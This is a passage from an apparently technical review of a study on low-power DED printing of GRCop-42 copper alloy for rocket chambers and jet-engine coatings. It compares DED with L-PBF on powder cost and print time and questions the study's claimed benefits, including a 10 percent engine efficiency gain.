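DED needs less powder to start with than L-PBF. An L-PBF machine has to surround the part with powder up to its full height. Gradl and colleagues estimated that an EOS M400, a large L-PBF printer, needs up to about 499 kilograms of GRCop-42. At $300 per kilogram, that costs roughly $150,000, even if the part weighs only a few kilograms. Most of the powder stays loose and can be reused, so the expense is mainly money tied up in stock. A small printer ties up much less, because a bed ten centimetres on each side holds only about 5 kilograms.

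A DED machine needs powder only for the metal it deposits and whatever misses the melt pool. Landes and colleagues also point out that the reach of its gantry or robot arm limits the size of the part, whereas an L-PBF part has to fit inside the powder bed. Both advantages are greatest for large parts, but the 500-watt setting is least suitable for those. At that power, a 20-kilogram liner would take about 500 hours, or three weeks nonstop. A 2,000-watt DED machine has the same advantages over L-PBF and could finish much sooner.

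L-PBF has already made rocket chambers cheaper. Landes and colleagues report that printing liners costs less than making them traditionally and cuts the schedule by more than half. They also report that GRCop-42 prints about 20 percent faster than GRCop-84. To save a chamber manufacturer money, low-power DED would have to cost less than L-PBF, and Fadhel and colleagues do not compare the two.

### The other benefits the team expects

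Fadhel and colleagues expect lower laser power to give a better surface, less distortion and fewer defects, and so less machining and heat treatment, but they measured none of these. The evidence they show is not encouraging. The team had to machine a rough outer shell off its 700-watt cylinder, and the 500-watt print had layers almost three times as thick, which usually leave a coarser surface.

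They also expect less wear on the laser's optics. This is plausible for each hour of use, but the 500-watt setting takes twice as many hours as the 950-watt one to print the same amount of metal, so the nozzle, powder feeder and motors would wear for longer. Without maintenance records, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Faster certification is less likely, at least at first. The paper bases this hope on consistent prints but has no data on repeated builds. A manufacturer that switched from an established process to the WSU settings would have to test the metal's strength, fatigue life and conductivity again, which could cost more than the search did.

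The largest benefit described in the paper is for jet engines. Fadhel and colleagues write that thin coatings of GRCop-42 on alloys such as Inconel 718 could let engines run hotter, and that a 50 °C increase could raise fuel efficiency by up to 10 percent. They give no source or calculation for the 10 percent figure, and they did not test the coatings in an engine.

A simple check suggests that the figure is too high. The best possible efficiency of a heat engine is

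η = 1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with both temperatures in kelvin. For an ideal engine that takes in heat at 1,500 °C and gives it off at 500 °C, raising the upper temperature by 50 °C improves the efficiency by about 2 percent. A real jet engine works differently and could gain more or less, but a gain of 10 percent would need strong evidence.

It is also unclear how the coating would allow a higher temperature. Jet engine makers often protect hot parts with ceramic coatings, which insulate the metal underneath, whereas GRCop-42 conducts heat easily. It could spread heat from a small hot spot over a wider area or help carry heat to a cooled surface, but it would not shield the Inconel from hot gas. GRCop-42 is also limited to about 800 °C, so a jet engine part would need cooling as effective as a rocket chamber's to benefit from the coating.
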